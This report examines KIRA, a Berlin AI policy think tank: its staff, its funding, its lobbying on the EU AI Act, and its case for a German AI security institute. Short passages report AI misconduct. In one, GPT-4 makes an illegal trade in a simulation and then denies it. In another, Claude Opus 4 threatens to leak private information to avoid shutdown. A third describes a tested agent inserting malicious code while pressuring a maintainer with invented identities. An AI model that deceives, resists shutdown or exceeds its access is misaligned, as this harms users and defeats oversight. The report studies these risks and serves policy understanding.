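# The KIRA Center in Berlin: its leaders, their views on AI risk and their policy proposals

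## Who founded and runs KIRA, and who pays for it

The KIRA Center is a small think tank in Berlin that works on artificial intelligence (AI) policy. The name is short for Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen, or centre for AI risks and impacts. Its director, Daniel Privitera, is also lead writer of the International AI Safety Report. According to Founders Pledge's *Daniel Privitera*, 96 experts write the report together and 30 countries support it. KIRA took in at most €180,000 in donations in 2025.

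According to its full entry in the German parliament's lobby register (*Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026), KIRA wants to help politicians and the public understand modern AI, bring science, politics, business and civil society into conversation, and encourage a constructive debate about the opportunities and risks. To do this, it does research and public relations work and holds workshops.

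The lobby register is also the main source on KIRA's staff and money. Organisations that try to influence the Bundestag or the federal government declare in it who lobbies for them, what they spend on lobbying, who their large donors are and which laws or decisions they want to change. The previous coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats made the register mandatory under pressure from lobbying scandals, according to the campaign group LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2024/25*. The organisations supply the information themselves and give amounts in bands of €10,000.

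KIRA is legally a gUG, a non-profit form of the German "entrepreneurial company". Founders can set up this kind of limited company with very little capital, but it must put a quarter of each year's profit into a reserve. The "g" stands for *gemeinnützig* (charitable). The tax office recognises the company as charitable, so it must spend its money on its charitable purpose and cannot pay profits to its owners. KIRA's *Jahresabschluss zum 31. Dezember 2023* (2025), its first annual accounts, lists share capital of €1,500.

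KIRA's registered purpose emphasizes danger more than its description in the lobby register does. According to the text reproduced in *Kira-Zentrum für KI-Risiken und -Auswirkungen gUG (haftungsbeschränkt)*, a page from the company-data service Implisense, KIRA exists to promote the democratic state, "insbesondere durch Aufklärung über mögliche Gefahren" (especially by educating people about possible dangers) that advanced AI poses to it, and about strategies for developing and using AI safely. A second purpose is to educate the public about the social consequences of advanced AI. Some of this wording follows from tax law, which requires German charities to choose their purposes from a statutory list that includes promoting democracy, but KIRA itself chose to emphasize danger.

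### What it lobbies for

KIRA's work focuses on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. "Narrow" AI, by contrast, does one job, and KIRA gives the example of a driver-assistance system. In its Lobbyregister entry, KIRA argues that the first draft of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, dealt only with narrow AI. KIRA campaigned for the law to cover general-purpose AI as well, and to place duties on the companies that provide the models, not only on those who use them.

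A later aim of KIRA's is a German AI security institute. Such institutes are state bodies that test advanced AI models and advise governments on their risks, but have no power to regulate. The usual template is Britain's AI Security Institute, which invites outside researchers to help test real models and contribute to technical advice for policy. KIRA envisions the German institute as an independent scientific body that spots AI-enabled threats to national security early and studies them.

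KIRA's list of aims has grown with the organisation. In April 2024 the only aim it declared was the AI Act. By December 2025 it had added the security institute, and by June 2026 the expansion of computing capacity for AI.

### The founding

KIRA was founded in 2023, most likely in March. It had no accounts to show when it joined the lobby register on 2 January 2024. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024) gives the reason that the organisation was newly founded in 2023. The accounts that followed cover 15 March to 31 December 2023. A new company's first financial year normally starts when the company does, so KIRA was probably founded on or very close to 15 March, although the accounts do not give the date on which the founders signed the articles.

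It is a little less clear who the founders were. Founders Pledge calls Privitera "the founder and Executive Director", and so does AIDAQ's *Daniel Privitera*, a speaker profile from a Berlin event. The company's records are consistent with this. Privitera is the only managing director in every version of the register entry from January 2024 to June 2026, and in 2023 KIRA recorded €8,000 of pay under the heading for managing directors who own shares. He was therefore almost certainly a shareholder in the first year.

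The Carnegie Council's *Anka Reuel*, a biography written around 2023 or 2024, describes the computer scientist as "a founding member of KIRA". A gUG has shareholders, not members, so the phrase probably means informally that she was in the group that started KIRA. Privitera could still be the founder in the legal sense. The phrase doesn't establish whether Reuel ever owned a share or drew a salary, and the accounts don't list the shareholders.

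Reuel does not appear to have a role at KIRA today. Her name is missing from every register entry, including the first, and the Belfer Center's more recent page *Anka Reuel* does not mention the think tank. She is a fellow of the Belfer Center and a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, with master's degrees from the University of Pennsylvania and the London School of Economics (LSE). She studies, among other things, whether the tests used to evaluate AI models measure what they are supposed to measure. She led the research for the chapter on responsible AI in Stanford's AI Index and published a large collaborative paper that identifies 89 areas where AI governance needs more technical work.

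### The people who run it now

Besides leading KIRA, Privitera has led the writing of the International AI Safety Report and was a vice-chair for the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose AI can meet their duties under the AI Act. Much of his influence probably comes from these two roles outside KIRA.

Philip Fox has a doctorate in philosophy from the Humboldt University of Berlin, according to Tech Policy Press' *Philip Fox*. He is now European AI Policy Lead and advises European governments in that role. AIDAQ's *Dr Philip Fox* also credits him as a co-author of the International AI Safety Report and of *Europe 2031*, which covers how Europe should prepare for much more powerful AI.

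Anton Leicht was a research assistant to a member of the Bundestag until December 2022, which KIRA has to disclose in the lobby register. His profile at MINT, a research group, also lists earlier work in German and EU politics, a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the LSE, and a doctorate in progress at the University of Bayreuth on how people could have a democratic say in what AI agents do. Tech Policy Press lists him as a policy specialist at KIRA.

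Leicht wrote for KIRA with Privitera in October 2024 (*Germany needs bundled expertise in AI*, 2024) and with Fox in March 2025 (*Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, 2025). KIRA still named him as one of its three lobbyists on 30 June 2026, alongside Fox and Privitera. This is good evidence that he still has a tie to KIRA, but the entry gives no job title or working hours. The list is also an imperfect guide to who works at KIRA, because Fox was missing from it as late as December 2025, nine months after he had signed the March paper on KIRA's behalf.

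### The money

KIRA has declared figures for three financial years. The Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), in its version of 16 April, gives the figures for 2023, its *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025) gives those for 2024, and the entry of June 2026 gives those for 2025. An organisation has to name a donor only if the gift exceeds €10,000 and makes up more than a tenth of all donations.

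| | 2023 (from March) | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying staff, in full-time posts | 2.00 | 1.20 | 2.25 |
| Spending on lobbying | €20,001–30,000 | €40,001–50,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| All donations | €70,001–80,000 | €140,001–150,000 | €170,001–180,000 |
| GTR Foundation | €30,001–40,000 | €30,001–40,000 | €110,001–120,000 |
| Reinhard Wiesemann | €10,001–20,000 | €50,001–60,000 | €30,001–40,000 |
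| Joel Richard | not named | €40,001–50,000 | not named |
| Mercator Stiftung | not named | not named | €10,001–20,000 |

KIRA's spending on lobbying at least doubled between 2024 and 2025, and may have tripled. Spending is a better sign of growth than the number of lobbying posts, because the rise from 1.20 to 2.25 posts may partly reflect how KIRA counts them, as well as how many people it employs. KIRA declared two full-time lobbying posts for 2023, yet its accounts for the same months show total staff costs of €15,190, too little to pay two people a normal salary for nine months. Some of that work must have been unpaid, badly paid or confined to a few weeks.

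In its first year, KIRA received €74,500 in donations and €14,935 in revenue, according to its accounts. Nearly all of the revenue came from ordinary taxable business, with customers who are not named in the accounts. KIRA spent about €35,000 and kept the remaining €54,188. A tax advisory firm prepared the accounts from KIRA's own records without auditing them. Business income was still one of KIRA's main sources of funding in 2024, but for 2025 KIRA lists only donations.

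A growing share of those donations comes from one donor, the GTR Foundation. In 2024 it was the smallest of three large donors, with 20% to 29% of the total. In 2025 its share was between 61% and 71%, depending on the exact sums within the bands. The foundation gave more that year, while donations from everyone else fell from between €100,000 and €120,000 in 2024 to between €50,000 and €70,000 in 2025.

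Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, set up the foundation in Berlin in 2023 with his sister Lisa Beckers, who is its managing director. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a directory of organisations that fund work on AI safety, gives its full name as the Global Technology Risk Foundation. It became KIRA's largest named donor in 2023, when KIRA was also new. In September 2026 Jan Beckers committed €50 million to the foundation over three to seven years, for work on dangers such as loss of control over AI, cyberattacks and the concentration of power. Manifund names KIRA, Apollo Research, the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Safe AI Germany as the foundation's grantees.

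Beckers also earns his living from technology shares. He founded the investment firm BIT Capital and, according to Founders Pledge's *Jan Beckers*, is responsible for its "Global Internet Leaders" funds. In February 2024 the firm promoted an interview, BIT Capital's *Jan Beckers on the AI rally and his crypto funds* (2024), in which he discussed the technology companies he was betting on after AI stocks rose. KIRA has argued for both binding rules and more computing capacity. Strict rules for the companies that build the most capable models might cost a technology investor money, while a large programme of data centres might earn him some. It seems likelier that a foundation concerned with technology risk chose a think tank that already shared its worries than that Beckers's investments shaped KIRA's proposals.

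KIRA's supporters and partners often call it independent. The register supports this in one sense. KIRA declares there that it lobbies only in its own interest, has no clients, collects no membership fees and received no public grant above €10,000 in any of the three years. No AI company is among the named donors. Smaller gifts can stay anonymous, but in 2025 they totalled at most €30,000. The stated purpose of every named donor's gift is KIRA's charitable aims in general, so none of these gifts is publicly tied to a particular paper or campaign.

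KIRA depends heavily on the foundation's money, though. The foundation's gift made up around two thirds of KIRA's donations in 2025, and the other donations would have covered at most 64% of what KIRA spent on lobbying alone. Dropping KIRA would make little difference to the foundation, since a gift of that size would be less than 2% of what Beckers' new commitment allows it to spend in an average year.

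## How dangerous its leaders think AI is, and how strictly they would regulate it

KIRA's leaders think advanced AI could do serious harm, but they want strict rules only for the few companies that build the most capable models. In late 2023 they disagreed with the German government, which wanted those companies to regulate themselves. The EU adopted binding rules close to what KIRA had asked for, and Privitera and Reuel then helped write the document that explains them in detail.

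### What they have said in their own names

In *Debate*, an opinion piece for the technology magazine *VDE dialog*, Fox (2024) gave three reasons for concern. One is that nobody can yet reliably control how advanced models behave. Fox's example is an experiment that Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce presented in November 2023, in which GPT-4 traded securities for an invented company in a simulation. The model made an illegal insider trade despite instructions to stay within the law, and at first denied it when a human supervisor asked. This is good evidence that a model can break a clear instruction and then conceal the breach, but one simulation can't show how often that would happen in ordinary use.

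Fox also worried about models that follow their instructions exactly, because governments could use them to watch their own people and terrorists could use them to attack critical infrastructure. He called it a democratic deficit that mostly American companies decide which values the models reflect and who benefits from them. He wanted more people to work on making AI safe, and he wanted a global minimum standard, which might include mandatory risk evaluations by independent testers. He did not say how likely a disaster was or when it might come.

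By 2026 Fox was more definite about timing. The Europe 2031 scenario, which he co-wrote, predicts that AI will change the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, and within years, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. In March 2025 Fox and Leicht had treated rapid progress as a bet that the United States and China were making, and asked what would happen to Germany if they were right. In 2024 Fox wrote mainly about people losing control of AI, while the later texts deal more with Europe losing out to the countries that have it.

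Privitera has written more about what governments should do than about the odds of catastrophe. In November 2023 he and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an essay in TIME, *How We Can Have AI Progress Without Sacrificing Safety or Democracy*, which argues that societies can pursue progress, safety and democracy at once.

Reuel's concerns come more from experiments. She co-wrote a 2024 study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, in which five language models played the leaders of nations in simulated conflicts. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The study recommends great caution before any government uses such models in military decisions. According to the Carnegie Council, Reuel also wants people who work on technical AI safety to cooperate more with those who work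 on governance. Her work is mostly about failures that researchers can already measure, whereas Fox is also concerned with systems more powerful than today's.

### The International AI Safety Report

The best-known work on AI risk that KIRA's staff have contributed to is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. As the host, Britain commissioned Bengio to deliver the report, according to the UK government (2025). Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, provided the secretariat.

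Privitera was the lead writer of the interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Privitera, Besiroglu and colleagues, May 2024) and of the first full edition (Mindermann, Privitera and colleagues, January 2025). He no longer holds the post. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl were lead writers of the second edition, published in February 2026. Privitera advised Bengio from February to July 2025, while the team planned that edition, and then consulted for the team.

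Fox's role has since grown. He co-authored both full editions, according to Europe 2031's *About*. He was also in the writing group for a November 2025 update (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) and was one of four "core writers" of the 2026 edition, which Leicht informally reviewed.

A team of more than 30 people wrote the report, led by the chair, the two lead writers and the chapter leads (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists commented on early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, to senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and industry, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The lead writers run this process with the chair and decide with the other writers which comments to accept. Neither governments nor companies can veto a finding.

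The report makes no policy recommendations and carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any individual contributor, so it is a poor guide to what Privitera or Fox personally believes. The second edition also represents less of a global consensus than the first. An American official sat on the panel for the first edition, but the second edition's list of panel countries includes China and not the United States. The United States withheld its support, according to a TIME headline cited in the encyclopedia article *International AI Safety Report*.

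Bengio and colleagues divide the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. The evidence is strongest for some kinds of misuse. Criminals already use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, and criminal groups and state-linked attackers use it in cyberattacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. It is still unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and equipment would hinder an attacker.

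The writers concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, but were improving in relevant areas. Models had also become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so tests can miss dangerous abilities. The writers used evidence published before December 2025, and models have become considerably more capable since then, so their conclusion is now less reassuring.

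Evidence on society-wide effects was mixed. The writers found no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as writing. They thought AI progress up to 2030 might stall, continue at its current pace or speed up sharply.

The writers call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. The 2023 argument over the AI Act was about this dilemma.

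### The fight over the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT was released. By November 2023, the Commission, the European Parliament and the member states were in their last round of negotiations on the law. Parliament and Spain, which chaired the member states' side, had proposed tiered rules, with stricter ones for "high-impact" foundation models, a term that then overlapped with general-purpose AI. According to Bareis (2023), the talks broke down on 10 November because Germany, France and Italy refused to accept the tiered approach.

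The three governments then wrote a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead of untested norms, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, so the law should regulate the applications, not the underlying technology. Developers would publish standard descriptions of their models and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. Economic interest also played a part, since France had a promising developer in Mistral and Germany had one in Aleph Alpha.

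Industry largely agreed with them. Another Table.Media article, *AI Act* (2023), reported that the main German and French business federations wrote to the negotiators to oppose two-tier rules. Google raised more technical objections in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (2023). It argued that the tiers had no clear definitions, that the proposed thresholds might be poor measures of risk in such a young field, and that hasty changes to the law could backfire.

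European digital companies feared that the AI Act would hurt new companies. In an open letter quoted in ITPro's *European AI startups risk being "regulated out of existence"*, they pointed out that only 8% of European companies used AI in daily operations and that the EU was home to 3% of the world's AI "unicorns", start-ups worth at least a billion dollars. These numbers show that Europe was already behind, but they aren't evidence that the AI Act was the cause, because it was not yet law.

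KIRA took the opposite side and wanted to legally require providers to disclose information about their models and evaluate them. A hospital or small software firm that builds on someone else's model cannot see how the developer trained it and usually cannot fix it. If the law places duties only on such users, European businesses end up responsible for faults in products that are mostly American. Privitera made a related argument in an interview with Visser (2023), in *AI Act*, saying that Europe would harm itself by letting developers in the United States write their own rules.

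He also made a concession to the other side, saying the strict rules should apply only to the strongest models. This addresses much of the start-ups' complaint, since a young European company was unlikely to build such a model soon. It does less to address Google's objections, since Google would be in the strict tier under almost any definition.

Some experts thought this concession went too far. At a Science Media Center Germany briefing (2023), one speaker warned that models below the level of GPT-4 could also carry significant risks, and called the light duties planned for them inadequate. The Mozilla Foundation similarly saw risks to people's rights and safety in foundation models generally, and more than 60 AI experts had co-signed its advice on how to regulate them. KIRA's position was therefore stricter than the German government wanted but narrower than many campaigners wanted.

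### What the law now requires

Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 that kept two tiers and made both binding. Codes remained only as a way for companies to show that they comply with the law. KIRA then urged the German government to vote for the text, according to its entry in the Lobbyregister. The government hesitated for several weeks but announced at the end of January 2024 that it would agree, and the member states' ambassadors approved the text unanimously on 2 February. Parliament approved it on 13 March, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

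Under the Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give the companies that build on the model the information they need, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

The stricter tier is for models with "systemic risk". Their providers must also test the models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The law presumes that a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Probably only a handful of models had reached that threshold when the negotiators chose it. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add models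 below the threshold or change the threshold.

Google's doubts about thresholds look stronger now than they did in 2023. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training and from giving it more computing power while it works on an answer. The threshold does not count computing power that customers use after release, so a model can become more capable, and perhaps more dangerous, without crossing it. This is a good reason to revise the threshold and to use the Commission's power to add models to the strict tier, but a weaker reason to drop that tier, because the largest training runs still tend to produce the most capable models.

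### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. To "assess and mitigate" a risk could mean writing a two-page memo or running laboratory tests for a year, and the Code of Practice is meant to clarify what the duties involve. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, which drafted the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts.

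Privitera was a vice-chair of the group on technical measures to reduce risk, which Bengio chaired. Reuel was a vice-chair of the group on how companies govern risk internally, chaired by Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament. Their groups' work and that of a third group, on identifying and assessing risks, went into a single chapter on safety and security. Two of KIRA's founders therefore helped draft the same chapter, although the AI Office had appointed them as individuals and they shared the drafting with seven other chairs and vice-chairs.

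The chapter applies only to models in the strict tier. A company that signs it must write a safety framework that sets in advance the levels of risk it will accept. For each model, it must examine at least four dangers: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It tests the model, compares the results with its limits, and adds safeguards or holds the model back if the risk is too high. It must send the AI Office a report on these assessments and safeguards before releasing the model, and tell the office quickly about serious incidents.

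The chapter also calls for evaluations by independent outsiders, much as Fox did in 2024. A company is exempt if, for instance, it can show that its model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. Companies also set their own risk limits, so the Code keeps some of the self-regulation that Berlin, Paris and Rome had wanted, but a regulator can check their work.

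Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and so has Mistral. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show by other means that they do.

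Many European companies were also unhappy with the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause important parts of it for two years. Jarek Kutyłowski, who runs the Cologne translation company DeepL, said the easiest way would be to have no AI Act, as Table.Media's *The easiest way would be not to have an AI Act* (2025) reported.

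Civil society groups had nearly the opposite complaint. The Code requires every signatory to examine four large-scale dangers, but gives companies far more freedom to decide whether to examine harms such as discrimination. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, has argued more broadly that the AI industry floods public debate with possible future risks to fend off regulation.

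That argument doesn't fit KIRA well, because KIRA used concern about powerful models to argue for binding duties on the companies that make them, and Google lobbied against the strict tier. But the groups are right that the choice of dangers has consequences. A company has limited staff for evaluations, and the Code directs them to catastrophes before the everyday unfairness that AI already causes.

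The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, which is close to Germany's liberal Free Democrats, also criticises the focus on existential risk. It wants more openness about who pays for research on such risks and who advises politicians about them. This is a fair demand to make of KIRA, which depends heavily on the GTR Foundation, and KIRA partly meets it through its entry in the lobby register.

### What the duties cost and what they protect

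The duties for new general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. As of December 2026, the Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how firmly it will use them.

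The two sides mainly disagree about whether binding duties on a few providers do Europe more harm than good. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* argues that the Act, together with the EU's data protection rules, will make Europe miss the largest technological change since the industrial revolution. The essay opens with a remark by Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Act's first draft, that "alarmism and time pressure" do not produce solid laws. The rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators added late and in a hurry, are an obvious target for that criticism.

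It is much harder to show that these particular rules have held Europe back. The strict tier covers a small number of companies, most of them American, and most of the leading ones have signed the Code. European developers had a more basic problem, a shortage of capital, before any of the duties applied. Aleph Alpha could raise around half a billion euros, while its large American competitors had tens of billions to invest. Removing the strict tier would do little to close that gap.

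A complaint about the rulebook as a whole is better supported. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) describes the EU's digital laws as overlapping, partly contradictory and increasingly hard for companies to navigate. One can accept this and still keep the duties on the strongest models. The Centre for Future Generations, for example, wants the EU to streamline its digital rules and also promote the Code as a global standard for safety. KIRA's demands are compatible with simplification too, since Fox and Leicht said that a German AI security institute should not create new regulation alongside the AI Act.

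The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepted that deregulation might bring the EU some gains, but warned that it could also weaken democratic oversight, the EU's credibility as a regulator, and even the technological independence that deregulation is supposed to deliver.

There is also little evidence that the duties protect people. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and most such measures were still voluntary. The leading companies had therefore already begun much of the work that the Code requires. The law mainly adds a ban on quietly stopping that work when a competitor pulls ahead, and this will have little effect unless the Commission is prepared to act against a company that tries to.

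## Whether Germany needs its own AI security institute

KIRA has argued since 2024 that the German state knows too little about the most capable AI models and needs an institute to study them. In June 2026 the government decided to found one, the German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI). As KIRA wanted, it has no regulatory powers. But so far it is only a joint project of two existing agencies, and the government has not settled its legal form, budget or pay.

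### KIRA's case

In October 2024 Privitera and Leicht compared Germany with countries that were quickly setting up AI security authorities, hiring top technical staff and consulting experts in special committees. They thought Germany showed far too little of this determination, which it needed partly to implement the AI Act well.

Five months later Fox and Leicht made a concrete proposal, mainly on national security grounds. A country without its own experts must rely on others to warn it of dangers from AI. They doubted that allies would always do so in time, especially when a finding mostly concerned the allies' own interests. They cited a report from the Hoover Institution, a conservative American think tank, which proposed a US-led AI coalition with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, but not Germany. Even if an ally does warn Germany, someone in Berlin must be able to understand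 the warning and act on it.

They did not think the EU's AI Office could fill the gap. It has no mandate for national security, and as a regulator it is less likely to win the trust of AI companies than a body that only advises.

The point about the mandate is strong. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei et al., 2026) also notes that each member state remains responsible for its own security, and that the AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on the EU market, regardless of how exposed any single country is. The point about trust is more debatable, because the AI Office can compel companies to cooperate, whereas a German institute has to ask. An advisory body is mainly useful for obtaining what companies share voluntarily, such as early access to unreleased models.

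An exchange in the Bundestag in July 2025 gives KIRA's complaint some support. The far-right AfD asked about tests in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The Bundesregierung (2025), the federal government, replied that it had no further information about the tests. It cited sources including the International AI Safety Report for its general knowledge of such models. A state with its own testing team could probably have said more, although ministries often answer opposition questions as briefly as possible.

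### The proposed design

Fox and Leicht wanted to give the institute at most three tasks: spotting new AI trends early and working out their political implications, advising the government on AI and national security, and doing technical research on AI-enabled threats. It would not study AI's general effects on society. They also wanted a clear division of labour with the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which oversees the AI Act in Germany.

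They proposed a GmbH, or limited company, owned by the federal government. Their model was SPRIND, the federal innovation agency, which funds risky projects and competes with private firms for staff. A GmbH has more freedom than an ordinary authority, but the legal form alone isn't enough, because German rules forbid federally funded bodies to pay their staff more than comparable federal employees. According to Pralle and colleagues, SPRIND can make exceptions only because a special law from 2023 allows it to. The same law lets SPRIND manage 30% of its yearly federal funding flexibly and carry it over into later years. In its Lobbyregister entry *AI Security Institute* (2025), KIRA therefore asks for an exemption from the pay rule, and also for access to classified material at a later stage.

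Fox and Leicht's benchmark for the budget was the roughly €60 million a year that Britain planned to spend on its institute. That is about what Germany spent in 2024 on interdisciplinary research into safe and ethical AI (€7.9 million) and on its five university AI centres (€50 million) combined. By that benchmark, €60 million is now too little, because the British institute has grown. It had just over 100 employees when Fox and Leicht wrote, and now has more than 250 and a budget of over €76 million, according to *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom.

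KIRA also wants the institute to be scientifically and politically independent, which a GmbH does not guarantee. As the only shareholder, the federal government would appoint the director and could issue instructions. A government can quickly redirect such a body, as the Trump administration did in 2025 when it renamed the American AI Safety Institute and gave it a mission more focused on competitiveness (Wählisch 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). A founding law would have to protect the German institute's freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

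### The objections

Germany could also have relied on its existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) led the government's work on AI security until 2026, according to DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026). In 2025 the federal government said that the international network of safety institutes was also open to other bodies, such as supervisory authorities. France set up its institute by bringing together four existing organisations, without creating a new legal entity.

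KIRA replies that national security lies outside the BNetzA's remit, and that companies confide less in a regulator. Pralle and colleagues suggest companies might fear that the BNetzA could use information they had volunteered to the institute to ask the European Commission to enforce the AI Act against them. But Fox and Leicht did not mention the BSI, whose work on cyberattacks overlaps most with what they proposed. The argument about trust also applies to the BSI, because it has enforcement powers, but the argument about remit does not, because information security is the BSI's job.

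Wählisch worries that several bodies would duplicate each other's work and produce competing assessments, and that nobody would be sure who must respond to a serious threat. In KIRA's answer, Fox and Leicht would limit the institute's work on safety standards to technical research, so that it does not compete with regulators and standards bodies. But they did not say who should act when the institute finds a dangerous model. The British institute cannot make a company delay a release or improve its safeguards, and it depends on the company's goodwill for access.

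Wählisch therefore wants a formal way for the institute's findings to reach an authority that can act on them. Pralle and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the BSI and BNetzA and keep confidential information about individual developers to itself. KIRA's design is closer to this second arrangement, which makes companies more likely to hand over their models but makes it less likely that someone acts on a finding. One compromise would be to keep ordinary results confidential and agree in advance which dangers are so serious that the institute must report them.

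Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) object that a mandate like the one KIRA proposes is too narrow. They want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals, public services and policing. Fox and Leicht had already argued against such a broad mandate, saying that a narrow focus keeps an institute able to act. Bitkom adds that other bodies already deal with labour law, consumer protection and data protection. A narrow mandate seems the better start for a new institute that will struggle to hire even a few leading specialists, though it is unclear whether those other bodies have the technical skill to examine advanced models.

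An accident at the British institute also raises doubts about how "unbureaucratic" a German one should be. In July 2026 an AI agent that the British institute was testing on the live internet tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It used invented identities to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. According to Wählisch, the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself. A German institute would need strict controls and constant monitoring, which cost money and slow the work down.

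### How the government came to found one

KIRA sent its paper to the Chancellery, the Foreign Office and the ministries then responsible for digital affairs and the economy on 17 March 2025, three weeks after a federal election. Germany had already supported creating AI security institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, along with nine other countries and the EU. By the time KIRA sent its paper, Germany and Italy were the only signatories not in the international network of these institutes.

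The question became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic warned that its new model, Claude Mythos, could find weaknesses in operating systems and delayed its release. The British institute tested Mythos before its release, while the German government at first had no access, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The lobbying letter *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (7 May 2026) cited British tests as proof that such models could carry out complex attacks on company networks by themselves. Germans also debated whether attackers might use Mythos against the country's financial system.

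The Mythos case supports KIRA's warning about depending on others, but a German institute might not have got access either. Anthropic could still have refused, and even the British institute can find it hard to get access to models before release.

On 8 June 2026 the National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, decided to found the institute. The next day Digital Minister Karsten Wildberger said that it should follow Britain's example, quickly test new models such as Mythos and advise the government, DPA reported. The institute began work in Berlin on 31 August without a ceremony, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026). The digital and interior ministries set it up together. The BSI handles cybersecurity and the BNetzA covers safety more broadly, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety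 Institute* (2026). Loss of control over powerful systems is a growing part of their work. Berlin is the seat only for this first phase, and the state of Saarland still hopes to bring the institute to Saarbrücken.

The government has announced little since then. Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026), an article on a company website, reports that neither ministry answered a question about staff and budget at the launch. On 27 October the parliament's news service reported that the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding, and intended to expand it step by step (Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026)). Reports on the launch name no director, although Bitkom had said that the necessary first step was to hire a technical head with a top international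 reputation.

| | KIRA's proposal | DE-AISI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory power | None | None |
| Host | Independent institute, clearly separate from the BNetzA | Virtual body inside the BSI and BNetzA, under two ministries |
| Legal form | Federally owned GmbH, like SPRIND | Undecided |
| Mandate | National security only | Cybersecurity and safety of advanced models at first; later also opportunities, and passing on findings to business and civil society |
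| Budget | About €60 million a year | No figure announced |
| Pay | Exemption from the federal pay rule | No exemption announced |

The BNetzA now helps run the institute, though KIRA wanted the two kept separate. This is the clearest departure from KIRA's plan, but it may be temporary, and the BSI has stressed that the institute will not regulate or supervise the market. The planned mandate is also wider than the one KIRA proposed, though much narrower than the one DFKI's researchers want. It is not yet clear whether the institute will follow KIRA's proposals on legal form, budget and pay.

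### How much influence KIRA had

There is no direct evidence that the government used KIRA's advice. The lobby register shows that KIRA sent its paper to four government offices, but not whether anyone there acted on it. The interior and digital ministries, which set up the institute, were not among the listed recipients. The digital ministry did not exist until May 2025.

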